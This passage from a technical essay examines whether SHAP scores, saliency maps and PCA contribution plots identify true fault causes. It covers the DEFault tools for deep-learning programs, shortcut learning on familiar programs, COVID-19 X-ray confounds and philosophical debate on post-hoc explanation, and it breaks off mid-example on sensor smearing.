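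In most cases, however, the check would have been hard to fail. Jahan and colleagues use a graph of how data flow through a transformer, and they also treat evidence as consistent if it comes from a component downstream of the fault. In ai-edge-torch#6, for example, the evidence came from the attention scores, which the model computes from its queries and keys. This is a reasonable account of that bug, but the same rule would accept most other components too. Ten of the feature groups for decoder models describe particular components. For a QKV fault, eight of the ten are either the QKV group itself or downstream of it. For a positional fault, nine qualify, all but the embeddings. A component group picked at random would therefore fit 80% or 90% of the time.

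Nobody had written down the expected groups before seeing the results, which also left some freedom in choosing the evidence. Importance scores rate whole groups, and the attention group contains six or seven kinds of measurement, so a high score for that group does not show that attention to padding tokens in particular was important. Jahan and colleagues describe the evidence they list as the group or measurement that "best reflects the faulty behavior", which is much easier to judge when one already knows the bug.

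The matches also come only from runs that DEFault++ had put in the right category. For these runs, a tool could point to the right part of the transformer all eight times without any importance scores, just by repeating its category as the explanation. It would point the developer to the mask for a masking fault and to the cache for a cache fault. The scores are worth reporting only if they add something to the category.

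Even the fix is an imperfect standard, because programmers can often repair a bug in more than one place. For diffusers#11903, they could attach LoRA to the fused layer, delete the old projections so that LoRA fails with an error, or block fusing before fine-tuning. Each repair changes different code, so an explanation of the same bug might match one repair and not another. Jahan and colleagues accept that agreement with a code change does not prove that the highlighted components caused the fault, and they call for independently validated annotations of the feature groups.

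### A stricter check

Those annotations should exist before anyone runs the tool. Two engineers who know the code could read each bug report and fix, then record which feature groups ought to score highly. They would need to keep the list short and preregister it, meaning publish it in advance. If they allowed two groups per bug, out of the 13 for decoder models, a top group chosen at random would match 15% of the time. Over eight bugs, that is about one match on average, and four or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Four matches would then be informative, which they are not when eight or nine component groups count as correct.

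Blinded raters could test whether the explanations are specific enough to be useful. For each bug fix, a rater would see four explanations, without the tool's diagnoses, and choose the one that belongs to the fix. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, so with eight fixes a rater would need at least five correct choices to make luck an unlikely explanation. The three decoys should come from other bugs in the same category. Otherwise a rater could succeed by noticing that an explanation about attention to padding belongs with a masking bug. Finding such decoys would take a larger collection of bugs, because the eight in the table include at most two from any category.

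The researchers should also run the same test on explanations that only repeat the category, and report results separately for right and wrong root causes. If raters matched explanations to fixes equally often in both groups, a plausible explanation would give a developer no reason to trust the root cause given with it.

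## SHAP scores and classifiers that recognise the program

DEFault++ takes its importance scores from the distances that produce its diagnosis. Jahan, Shah and colleagues built its predecessor, DEFault, for programs that train neural networks in general (*Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, 2025). DEFault applies SHAP to a trained classifier and turns the scores into something close to a repair instruction.

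While a program trains, DEFault records 23 runtime features, such as loss, gradients, activations and memory use. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, uses them to predict whether the program is faulty. Seven more forests predict which categories of fault it has. If they predict a layer fault, meaning a mistake in the network's structure, DEFault switches to static features, which it reads from the code without running it. These include the number of layers of each type, the number of neurons, and the input and output shapes. A separate forest uses the static features to predict whether the program has a layer fault, and SHAP gives each feature a score for its contribution to that prediction. Jahan and colleagues treat the top-scored feature as the likely root cause.

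The SHAP scores therefore explain a different classifier from the one that first reported the layer fault. The runtime forest may have detected the fault from vanishing gradients, which are not an input to the static forest. Jahan and colleagues report 86% accuracy on layer faults for the runtime forest but give no figure for the static one. When they used static features alone to detect faults of every kind, the classifier was right for 62.5% of test programs. About 62.7% of the test programs were faulty, so always answering "faulty" would have been about as accurate. Static features may be more informative about layer faults, but an explanation of the static forest is of little use until someone measures the forest's accuracy on those faults.

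### From a missing softmax to a repair

Jahan and colleagues illustrate DEFault with a program from a Stack Overflow question. The program grades car crashes in photographs as minor, moderate or severe, and it is right about 32% of the time, no better than guessing. The accepted answer identified three mistakes. The final layer needed three neurons, one per grade. It should have used softmax, which turns the outputs into probabilities that add up to 1, instead of sigmoid, which treats each output separately. The loss function was also wrong for a task with more than two classes.

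SHAP gave the highest scores to two static features that count softmax functions. The count was zero, and Jahan and colleagues infer from this that the program needs a softmax. They are right in this case, but the score by itself shows only that the zero count moved the static forest towards "layer fault", relative to its average output.

A recommendation to add a softmax also requires evidence that changing the count from zero to one changes the forest's decision, and that adding the softmax makes the program learn. Editing the count and rerunning the forest tests the first, but only retraining the program can test the second.

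Many correct programs contain no softmax. A program that predicts house prices doesn't need one, and a program that answers a yes-or-no question can use a sigmoid. If most of the forest's training programs sort things into several classes, the forest may treat a softmax count of zero as a sign of a fault in any program. A developer who follows the same inference might then add a softmax to a yes-or-no program with a single output neuron. Softmax over a single output always returns 1, so the program would give the same answer to every question. Adding a softmax suits the car-crash program because its task has three mutually exclusive grades, which the score doesn't show.

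DEFault's advice can also be too vague to act on. In a case study of PixelCNN, a model that generates images, the hidden layers had 32 neurons instead of 64, and the model had three residual blocks instead of six. DEFault's top three messages were to check the number and configuration of dense layers, the maximum number of neurons in a layer, and the convolutional layers. Jahan and colleagues count this as a successful diagnosis. The messages concern layers and neurons, but they give no target value and do not indicate whether to add or remove neurons.

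### Seven layer faults

Jahan and colleagues tested the SHAP rankings on seven layer faults from a benchmark of 52 real faulty programs taken from *DeepFD* (2022), the paper on an earlier diagnosis tool. The feature that matched the known root cause ranked first for four of the seven faults (57.1%) and in the top five for six (85.7%). With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for the first-place rate runs from about 18% to 90%.

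A useful comparison would be a fixed list, the same for every program, of the five static features that most often need correcting. If most layer faults involve neuron counts and activation functions, this list might also contain the right feature for six of the seven programs.

The test may also have been too strict, because it accepted only the known root cause. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) looked for alternative repairs that worked at least as well as the known one. Counting these as correct too raised the highest average recall (the share of known faults found) among existing tools from 0.31 to 0.61.

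### Programs the classifier has never seen

Jahan and colleagues made the 14,652 programs in DEFault's dataset by altering 60 originals, which gives about 244 versions of each. They used 70% of the versions for training and split the rest between validation and testing, with no stated rule to keep versions of one program together. Without one, most test programs would have other versions of the same original in the training data. A classifier could then score well by recognising the program and predicting the faults that were common in its training versions. This would be shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere.

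*Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (Jahan, 2026) measures this problem using DynFault, a collection of 5,542 training traces that Jahan assembled from 38 programs with injected faults. A trace records measurements such as loss and accuracy after each epoch (one pass through the training data). Jahan trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, on the first five epochs and tested it twice, first allowing runs of the same program in both training and test data, then holding out whole programs. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate over the fault types so that common ones do not dominate.

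| Task | Chance | Programs also in training | Unseen programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fault types | 0.25 | 0.469 | 0.279 |
| Six fault types | 0.17 | 0.468 | 0.178 |
| Three fault families | 0.33 | 0.518 | 0.391 |

The main result is from the four-type task, where the 95% confidence interval on unseen programs runs from 0.232 to 0.319, which includes chance. The six-type task adds activation faults, which occur in only two programs, and regularisation faults, which occur in only one. When Jahan holds out that program, the classifier has no regularisation faults to learn from. Accuracy on the three broad families stays above chance on new programs, so some information does carry over.

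Jahan repeated the four-type test with the runtime features and random forests that DEFault and DeepFD use. Both scored above 0.65 on familiar programs and 0.32 on unseen ones. A random forest can learn more complicated patterns than logistic regression, but most of the extra accuracy disappeared on unseen programs.

### Is the classifier recognising the program?

Low accuracy on unseen programs can mean that a classifier recognises programs, but it can also mean that the same fault looks different in each program, so knowledge of the fault does not transfer. Jahan used four controls to investigate.

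Jahan trained a classifier to name the program instead of the fault. It was right for 62% of runs, compared with 2.6% for random guessing among the 38 programs. The measurements therefore contain enough information to recognise many programs, but this does not show that the fault classifier uses that information.

**Shuffled labels.** Jahan next shuffled the fault labels among each program's runs. This breaks the link between a run's measurements and its fault but keeps each program's mix of faults. Suppose 90% of program P's runs have layer faults and 90% of program Q's have loss-function faults. A classifier that recognises the two programs can be right 90% of the time, with or without shuffling, by predicting "layer" for P and "loss function" for Q. On the six-type task, accuracy was still 0.41 with shuffled labels, compared with 0.47 with the real labels and 0.17 by chance. About four-fifths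 of the classifier's advantage over chance therefore remained without any information about individual faults. This is the strongest evidence for a shortcut, but the proportion may be smaller on the four-type task. Recognising a program is especially useful when a fault type occurs in only one or two programs.

Normalising the features within each program, so that every program has the same average and spread, removes many of the differences between programs. This reduced accuracy at naming the program from 0.62 to 0.10. On the six-type task, accuracy fell from 0.468 to 0.325 on familiar programs and from 0.178 to 0.158 on unseen ones. Jahan concludes that normalisation removed shortcuts without removing knowledge that transfers. The claim about shortcuts is better supported than the claim about transfer, because accuracy on unseen programs was already close to chance and had little room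 to fall. The remaining accuracy of 0.325 on familiar programs may reflect real knowledge of how faults look in those programs.

Jahan also compared the programs' measurements directly, using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. The median squared distance over all 703 pairs of programs was 0.716, which Jahan considers substantial. Some of that distance may come from the programs' different mixes of faults. Comparing only runs with the same type of fault would separate the effect of the program from that of the fault.

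Together, the controls make it likely that much of the accuracy on familiar programs comes from recognising them. They do not rule out a smaller effect from less varied training data, because holding out a fifth of the programs leaves Jahan's classifier about 30 to learn from instead of 38.

Researchers who diagnose machine faults have had the same problem. A bearing's vibrations can identify the individual bearing, so a model may memorise which bearing has which fault. Earlier studies found that accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 40% and 60% under stricter splits between training and test data, but those splits also left fewer bearings to learn from. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) therefore tested the same trained model on signals from familiar bearings and from new ones. The performance gap remained, and they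 could attribute it to the overlap between training and test data. Jahan's programs would allow the same comparison, by training one classifier on 30 programs and testing it on new runs of those 30 and on runs of the other eight.

### What a faithful score would describe

If a classifier recognises the program, a faithful importance score could describe how it does so. Suppose program P has large activations whether or not it is faulty, and most of its faulty versions have layer faults. The classifier learns to answer "layer fault" when activations are large. A correct score attributes the diagnosis mostly to the activations. Overwriting them changes the diagnosis, so the explanation passes a test of internal faithfulness. But a developer who investigates the activations will find that they are normal for this program.

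Another of Jahan's experiments shows which measurements can lead to such shortcuts. The task was to detect a large gap between training and validation accuracy. Jahan started with loss and accuracy, then added measurements of gradients, learning rate, activations and hardware use. This raised the AUC (0.5 for guessing) from 0.874 to 0.897 on familiar programs but lowered it from 0.858 to 0.612 on unseen ones. Leaving out the activation measurements reversed more of this drop than leaving out any other group, though leaving out hardware use also helped.

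When Jahan and colleagues applied SHAP to the forest that DEFault uses to detect faults, GPU memory use was among the five most influential features. They suggest that it reveals unusual operations or data transfers. But memory use also depends on the size of the network and its inputs, so it could help a classifier tell programs apart. Removing this and their other new features lowered DEFault's accuracy from 97% to 93%. The drop confirms that the features helped on the test programs, but it doesn't show whether they did so by revealing faults or by identifying the program.

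This explanation is plausible but not established. Jahan did not compute SHAP scores for DynFault, and the experiments covered runtime features, whereas DEFault's repair suggestions come from static ones. Static features might make programs even easier to recognise, because an injected fault usually leaves most of the code unchanged. However, the seven layer faults came from a separate benchmark, so their results do not depend on how Jahan and colleagues split the altered programs.

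Researchers could test the static forest by computing SHAP scores for healthy and faulty versions of the same program. If a feature pushes the forest towards "layer fault" equally strongly in both versions, it describes the program rather than the defect.

The evaluation of DEFault++ gives some protection against shortcuts. Jahan and colleagues held out whole pairs of a model and a task, such as BERT with a particular text-classification task, so all runs of a pair stayed together. But the same model could appear in training with another task. The encoder data consist of 20 pairs, from four models and five tasks, divided into five folds. If each fold holds four pairs, no fold can contain all five of a model's pairs, so every model in the test data also appears in training. A classifier could therefore still use a model's characteristic behaviour as a cue. This cue would be more useful if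 the models had different mixes of faults. A stricter evaluation would hold out every run of one model.

### A feature and its exact copy

Even when a classifier has learned about faults, there is still a choice about what its SHAP scores should describe. Janzing and colleagues use a model that reads one feature and ignores an exact copy of it, as the vibration classifier did with temperature. Another example is based on the car-crash program. Suppose a missing softmax and a wrong loss function always occur together in a collection of programs. Half the programs contain both mistakes and fail, and the other half contain neither and work. A classifier predicts failure from the softmax column alone.

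As with the vibration classifier, the marginal rule gives a failing program scores of ½ for the softmax and 0 for the loss function, while the conditional rule gives ¼ to each. A second classifier that reads only the loss-function column would make identical predictions on these programs. Its marginal scores would be 0 for the softmax and ½ for the loss function, but its conditional scores would still be ¼ each. Chen and colleagues describe marginal scores as "true to the model" and conditional scores as "true to the data".

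Neither set of scores reveals which mistake makes the programs fail. There are at least four possibilities, and each calls for a different repair.

| What makes the programs fail | Result of correcting only the softmax | Result of correcting only the loss function |
|---|---|---|
| The missing softmax | Program works | Program still fails |
| The wrong loss function | Program still fails | Program works |
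| Either mistake by itself | Program still fails | Program still fails |
| Only the two together | Program works | Program works |

The records are the same in all four cases, so a classifier trained on them and its SHAP scores would be the same too, whichever variant of SHAP an engineer chose. To tell the cases apart, the engineer needs a program with only one of the mistakes, which is easy to make by correcting the other.

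Chen and colleagues compared marginal and conditional scores using a model trained on loan records to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by importance under each method and reset them to their average values one by one. The predicted risk fell faster when they followed the marginal ranking. That ranking is therefore more useful to an applicant who wants the model to approve a loan. The result doesn't show that the changes would make the applicant more likely to repay, because they measured only the prediction.

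Later work supports both sides of the argument. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional scores, objects that marginal scores require the model's output for implausible combinations of features. In the example above, the marginal calculation uses programs with only one of the two mistakes, although the training data contained none. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) accepts marginal scores for questions about intervening on a model's inputs but prefers conditional scores for identifying which features are informative in the data. Sarpong and Commey consider marginal scores the natural choice for debugging if the features can be changed independently. They recommend that every paper state which variant it uses. Jahan and colleagues write that DEFault uses SHAP but don't state the variant.

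### Adding causal assumptions

Some researchers have built causal assumptions into the scores. One such method is do-SHAP, which defines the value of a set of features as the expected outcome when someone sets those features by intervention. With $Y$ as the outcome and $s$ as the values of the features in the set $S$, it uses

$$v(S) = E[Y \mid do(S = s)]$$

in the Shapley formula. Applied to the program's failure itself, do-SHAP gives the missing softmax ½ and the loss function 0 if only the softmax matters, and the reverse if only the loss function matters. This assumes that neither mistake causes the other. The scores are ¼ each both when either mistake is enough to cause failure and when only the two together are. A developer must correct both mistakes in the first situation but only one in the second, so even correct causal scores can leave the repair undecided.

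*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* assumes that the causal structure is known and that every combination of values can occur. An exact copy violates the second assumption, because the records never show one mistake without the other.

Under do-SHAP, a feature that is not upstream of the outcome scores zero. If the outcome is a fault, all of its symptoms therefore score zero. For the clogged nozzle, these include temperature and vibration, and zero is correct because neither clogs the nozzle. But the scores would no longer show a mechanic the clues that led to the right machine.

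Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, propose a score that keeps informative symptoms. Their example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the glucose reading:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

Here $G$ is glucose, $C$ is carbohydrate intake, $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is random variation. Ignoring $U$, a glucose reading of 125 is normal for a healthy patient with a carbohydrate intake of 100, but it indicates diabetes in a patient who ate nothing. For the same glucose reading, diabetes is therefore less likely if the patient ate a large breakfast. High carbohydrate intake gets a negative conditional Shapley value as a result, which someone could misread as evidence that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

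Martin and Haufe's method treats the feature being scored as observed and the other features as set by intervention. Setting the glucose reading by hand would break its link with both breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrates score zero. Glucose still gets credit, including for the benefit of knowing what the patient ate. The calculation requires a causal graph, which Martin and Haufe acknowledge is often hard to obtain without expert knowledge.

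Fault diagnosis can have the same structure. A training loss of 2 may be normal on a difficult task and a sign of a fault on an easy one, so a classifier can make better use of the loss if it recognises the program. Recognition is then useful context rather than a shortcut. Conditional scores may credit the features that identify the program, even if those features are unrelated to the fault. With the right causal graph, Martin and Haufe's method would assign that credit to the loss. The loss is still a symptom, as glucose is of diabetes, so the developer would have to find the defect that raised it.

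## Chest X-ray networks and the step from model to mechanism

A medical classifier can learn to recognise where an X-ray came from, just as a fault classifier can learn to recognise the program. In 2020, several research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained similar networks to find out what they relied on (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). Here the diagnosed system is a patient and the root cause is an infection, and an X-ray shows, at best, what the infection does to the lungs.

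DeGrave and colleagues took their 408 positive training images from a collection that others had gathered from scientific papers and websites. The negative images came from 112,120 chest X-rays released by a single American hospital, the NIH Clinical Center. Every systematic difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering, therefore also separated positive images from negative ones, so a network could score well by telling the sources apart.

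The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on images from elsewhere, even though the positive and negative Spanish images came from the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better. The researchers also tested whether the drop arose because images chosen for publication show the disease more clearly than ordinary ones, such as the Spanish images. The drop remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

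### Exchanging the markers

DeGrave and colleagues computed saliency maps, which are heatmaps of each pixel's importance score, to see what the networks were using. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart and the laterality markers, which label the patient's left or right side. Radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19 in any of these places, but the markers differed in style between the positive and negative sources.

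The researchers then swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image and measured the change in log odds, the logarithm of the odds that the network assigns to COVID-19. The negative image's log odds rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The positive image's log odds fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's log odds by more than the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative image's log odds by more.

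The random patches control for the disturbance that any pasted patch causes, but most contain no lettering. A stricter control would exchange markers between two images from the same source, which should have little effect. The numbers also come from a single pair of images, so they don't show how much of the networks' accuracy came from markers.

| Test | What it showed about the networks | What it left open |
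|---|---|---|
| Images from other hospitals | Half of their performance did not carry over | Which features were responsible |
| Saliency maps | Which regions probably influenced the output | Whether changing those regions would change the output |
| Exchanged markers | A marker can shift the output a long way | How often markers decided the diagnosis |

Exchanging markers is an intervention on the network's input, so, as with the vibration classifier, it gives causal evidence only about the network. The same would be true of editing the lungs. If clouding the lungs in a negative image made the network report COVID-19, this would show that the network uses cloudy lungs. Doctors know from examining and testing patients that cloudy lungs can be a sign of COVID-19.

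### What a convincing heatmap is worth

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) have since tested on a much larger scale whether a sensible-looking heatmap means that the diagnosis is right. They trained two networks on the NIH images: a DenseNet-121 (the design that DeGrave and colleagues had used) and a vision transformer. Each network made 303,768 decisions, each about one possible finding in one image. The images came from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks reported were wrong, depending on the network and the site, so a warning sign would have been valuable.

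Chapagai and colleagues scored each heatmap by its enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the importance that falls inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

If the chest covers 60% of the image and receives 90% of the importance, $E$ is 1.5. An evenly spread heatmap has an $E$ of 1. The table compares how well enrichment and the DenseNet's confidence separated its correct findings from its wrong ones. Guessing would give 0.5. Confidence here means how far the network's output was above the threshold for reporting a finding. The last column shows the effect of adding enrichment to an error detector that had used only confidence measures.

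| Images from | Enrichment | Confidence | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

Enrichment made the detector worse in Hanoi because Chapagai and colleagues had fitted the detector to the NIH images. In those images, among equally confident findings, more concentrated heatmaps went with slightly more mistakes. The detector therefore rated findings with concentrated heatmaps as more likely to be wrong, although in Hanoi they were less likely to be wrong. Most of this reversal probably reflects which findings the network reported at each site, because enrichment was close to useless for detecting mistakes within individual findings at both sites.

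Enrichment is a coarse measure because it cannot distinguish a heatmap on the diseased part of a lung from one on a healthy part. Heatmaps can also fall on real abnormalities when the network's label is wrong, and Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) found in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* that they did so more than chance would predict. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence lies in the chest just as it does when the network is right.

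An explanation can be faithful to a wrong diagnosis, so these results don't mean that the heatmaps misdescribed the networks. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, the heatmaps also passed the check in which researchers randomise a network's weights.

Other heatmaps do fail as descriptions of the model. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) studied vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. They compared each model's attention heatmap with the effect of occlusion, which means covering parts of the X-ray, in this case with grey patches. For several versions of the medical model MedGemma, the correlation was between −0.17 and −0.05 on one dataset and about +0.06 on another, so attention was a poor guide to what drove the answer. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of +0.14, but the X-ray barely influenced its answers, which agreed 99.1%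 of the time with those it gave from the text alone.

### When the model is accurate and the explanation faithful

Better methods might produce more faithful heatmaps. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfect explanation of a perfectly accurate model would not justify a claim about mechanism. They write $f$ for the real phenomenon, $h^*$ for the model and $g^*$ for the explanation:

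$$f \leftarrow h^* \leftarrow g^*$$

Each arrow points from an approximation to what it approximates. Researchers check reliability by comparing the model's predictions with real outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison uses information about how the phenomenon produces its outcomes, so passing both checks cannot show that the model works as the phenomenon does.

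Oh and Jin support this with three cases. The easiest to catch is a confound that stops predicting the diagnosis in data from elsewhere, and their example is the COVID-19 study. The saliency maps highlighted the markers and the lungs that the networks used in the same way, so a reader had to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for to recognize that the markers were spurious.

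A confound is harder to detect when it holds everywhere a network can be tested. DeGrave and colleagues found a possible example in patient positioning, which differed between positive and negative images in both the American and the Spanish data. If this were true at every hospital, testing at another hospital might not distinguish a network that uses signs of disease from one that uses only position.

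| Patient | Network that reads disease | Network that reads position | Can researchers find such patients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, positioned like the sick | COVID-19 | COVID-19 | Yes |
| Healthy, positioned like the healthy | No COVID-19 | No COVID-19 | Yes |
| Sick, positioned like the healthy | COVID-19 | No COVID-19 | No |

Both networks would get the same score at every hospital. Testing at another hospital would either break the pattern, which turns this into the easier case, or leave their scores equal. A single patient of the third kind would distinguish them, but researchers would have to create that example by editing an image or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Either step requires knowledge about the disease or the hospital.

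This case shows the limits of accuracy more clearly than the limits of explanation. A faithful explanation would distinguish the two networks because they use different features. DeGrave and colleagues saw from the saliency maps that the shoulders seemed to matter. When they moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where positive images tend to show them, the log odds of COVID-19 rose by 6.57. The maps led them to the confound, and recognising it took only the common knowledge that raised shoulders are not a sign of COVID-19. The gap between explaining the model and explaining the disease is more serious when nobody knows whether a highlighted feature belongs to the disease.

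In the last case, the model is right about every input and uses no confound, but works differently inside. For example, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan discusses two programs that compute factorials. To compute 7!, one keeps a running product as it counts up to 7. The other counts down to 1, storing the multiplications it still has to do, and then carries them out. Both return 5,040, so the answer doesn't show which method produced it.

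Suppose nature "computes" an outcome in one of these ways. A scientist's model could be perfectly accurate, and its explanation perfectly faithful, whether the model uses nature's method or the other one. The evidence would look equally good in both cases. Oh and Jin argue that if the scientist believes the explanation and happens to be right about nature, this is luck and not knowledge. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, makes a related argument about scientific hypotheses that AI models generate from observations. Many incompatible mechanisms can fit the same data, so accurate predictions and a coherent explanation are not enough to identify the right one.

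The scope of this argument depends on what "every input" includes. Suppose a model predicts the temperature of a cutting tool from the flow of coolant, and remains accurate when an engineer changes the flow by hand. A faithful explanation would then correctly describe how the temperature responds to the flow, even if the model's internal steps did not resemble heat transfer. The argument is therefore stronger against claims about inner mechanism than against claims about what a change would do. But accuracy on ordinary records is not enough to show that the model remains accurate when the flow is changed, as in the damper example with the vibration classifier, so the engineer has to test this on real machines.

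### How-possibly and how-actually

Philosophers of science distinguish how-possibly explanations, which describe a mechanism that could produce a phenomenon, from how-actually explanations, which identify the mechanism that does. Sullivan's example is a model of segregation that Thomas Schelling built with two types of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type, and after enough moves the board is segregated. The model shows that mild preferences could segregate a city, but researchers need evidence about a particular city's residents to claim that such preferences did segregate it.

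Oh and Jin conclude that an accurate model and a faithful explanation are not enough to support a how-actually claim. They allow a how-possibly claim if the explanation fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems or can be tested. The last condition is easy to meet for most faults in machines and programs. For example, if a missing softmax may be why a program fails, a developer can test this by adding one and retraining.

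Sullivan argues that a model's opacity is usually not what prevents people from learning about the world with it. The main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Sullivan compares three networks that are equally opaque:

- A network that recognises skin cancer from photographs has a strong link, because doctors already know a great deal about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer.
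- "Deep patient", which predicts diseases from medical records, has a weaker one. It did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. The network may therefore have relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests.
- A network that guessed sexual orientation from dating-site photographs has a very weak one. Its developers took its accuracy as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although many of the features it used were cultural, such as grooming.

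On this view, confidence that a highlighted feature is connected to the phenomenon should match the strength of the outside evidence for that connection. Examining the network's internals further would not supply that evidence.

In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) thinks Sullivan gives such models too large a role in explanation. Jensen sees them as summaries of real patterns whose causes remain unknown, and calls this lack of knowledge "mechanism uncertainty". The cutting machine's records also don't show what causes the patterns in them.

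### The defence of post-hoc explanation

Before writing the critique with Jin, Oh defended post-hoc explanations in a 2024 paper, *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*. A separate method produces these explanations for a model too complex to read directly. Oh's defence has two principles. "Mediated understanding" means that scientists learn from a model by going back and forth between its behaviour, the explanations, their own knowledge of the subject and experiments. "Bounded factivity" means that an explanation can be useful without being completely true, as long as scientists state its limits and test what follows from it.

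Oh uses these principles to answer two criticisms. Cynthia Rudin objects that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model. Oh replies that scientists accept simple, readable models even though these only approximate the world. The comparison is partly fair, but a post-hoc explanation approximates a model that itself approximates the world, and either approximation can be wrong. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues worry that explanations make people overconfident. Oh answers that human experts also rationalise their judgements, and that the remedy in both cases is to test the explanations.

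Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to recognise the disease in images of pancreas tissue. Research on the disease has concentrated on beta cells, which produce insulin, but the best network relied more on other cell types and on nerve structures. The explanations also led the researchers to measure the distance between fat cells and the islets, the clusters of cells that release hormones. They found that fat cells were significantly closer to the islets in patients with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

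The distances are a fact about the patients, whatever the network relied on, so they are the kind of outside evidence that Oh and Jin later asked for. They confirm a difference between patients with and without diabetes, but they don't show that fat cells damage the islets, which Oh presents as a hypothesis. The disease might change the tissue, or something else might cause both. Researchers could test the hypothesis by exposing healthy islets to the substances that fat cells release. The defence and the critique are compatible because the explanation suggested what to measure, and the measurement supported a claim about the disease.

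In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan defends the more ambitious position that a model doesn't have to resemble what it represents if someone knows how to translate between them. A photograph with inverted colours supports the same conclusions about a person as an ordinary one, if the viewer knows to invert the colours back. For the skin-cancer network, an explanation method would translate the network's weights into visible features, and a further step would translate those features into claims about moles. Sullivan accepts that this further step may be unknown. Oh and Jin reply that whatever makes it trustworthy comes from outside the model, and they seem to be right about this. For the COVID-19 networks, a correct translation would have to state that a marker shows which collection the image came from, and no analysis of the network could have established that.

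### Building causes into the model

Another way to defend the step from model to mechanism is to restrict the model in advance. Developers could allow only models in which a clogged nozzle heats the tool and the heat makes it vibrate. A faithful explanation of the trained model would then also describe the machine's causal structure. Oh and Jin accept this, but point out that the developers supplied that structure. It is still outside knowledge, added before training instead of afterwards.

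A causal structure extracted from an ordinary predictive model is not guaranteed to be right, even if the model is accurate. *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* describes new methods for extracting such structures but warns that the results will often miss confounders or simply be wrong. They can still serve as a starting point for an explanation.

Oh and Jin add that causal restrictions constrain a model only down to a certain level of detail. Developers may force a model to go from nozzle to temperature to vibration, but it may still calculate each step in a way unrelated to how the machine works. They could specify those calculations too, but if they specified the whole mechanism, they would not have learned it from the model.

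This answer is convincing about where the structure comes from, but it understates what the data can add. Developers may know that a clogged nozzle heats the tool but not by how much, and a suitably restricted model can learn that from records. A repair also doesn't usually depend on the finest level of detail. A mechanic has to know that clearing the nozzle will cool the tool, but not how the coolant flows inside it. The developers do need good evidence for the links they build in, because a faithful explanation of the model will describe a wrong link as clearly as a right one.

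## Industrial faults whose true source is known

Engineers can sometimes check importance scores directly because they caused the fault themselves. If they bias one sensor or crack one bearing, they know which measurements should score highly. Jahan and colleagues had no record of which measurements should score highly for DEFault++.

### Dividing an alarm among sensors

Process engineers used a form of importance score more than two decades before SHAP. Their monitoring systems often use principal component analysis (PCA), which learns from normal records how the sensor readings vary together. The part of new readings that does not fit this pattern is the residual, and its squared length is the squared prediction error (SPE). A large SPE sets off an alarm. A contribution plot then shows how much of the SPE comes from each sensor, and engineers first suspect the sensor with the largest contribution.

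Let $x$ hold each reading's deviation from its normal average, and let $C$ be the matrix that extracts the residual. Then

$$\text{SPE} = \|Cx\|^2 = \sum_j (Cx)_j^2$$

and the contribution of sensor $j$ is $(Cx)_j^2$. Suppose that sensor $i$ reads too high by $f$ while every other reading is at its average. The residual at sensor $j$ is then $C_{ji}f$, so its contribution is

$$c_j = C_{ji}^2 f^2$$

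Unless $C_{ji}$ is zero, sensor $j$ receives part of the credit even though it is working properly. Engineers call this effect smearing.

Smearing can put a healthy sensor in first place. Take two sensors whose readings always satisfy $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 = 0$ in normal operation. Any residual then lies along the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, and

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

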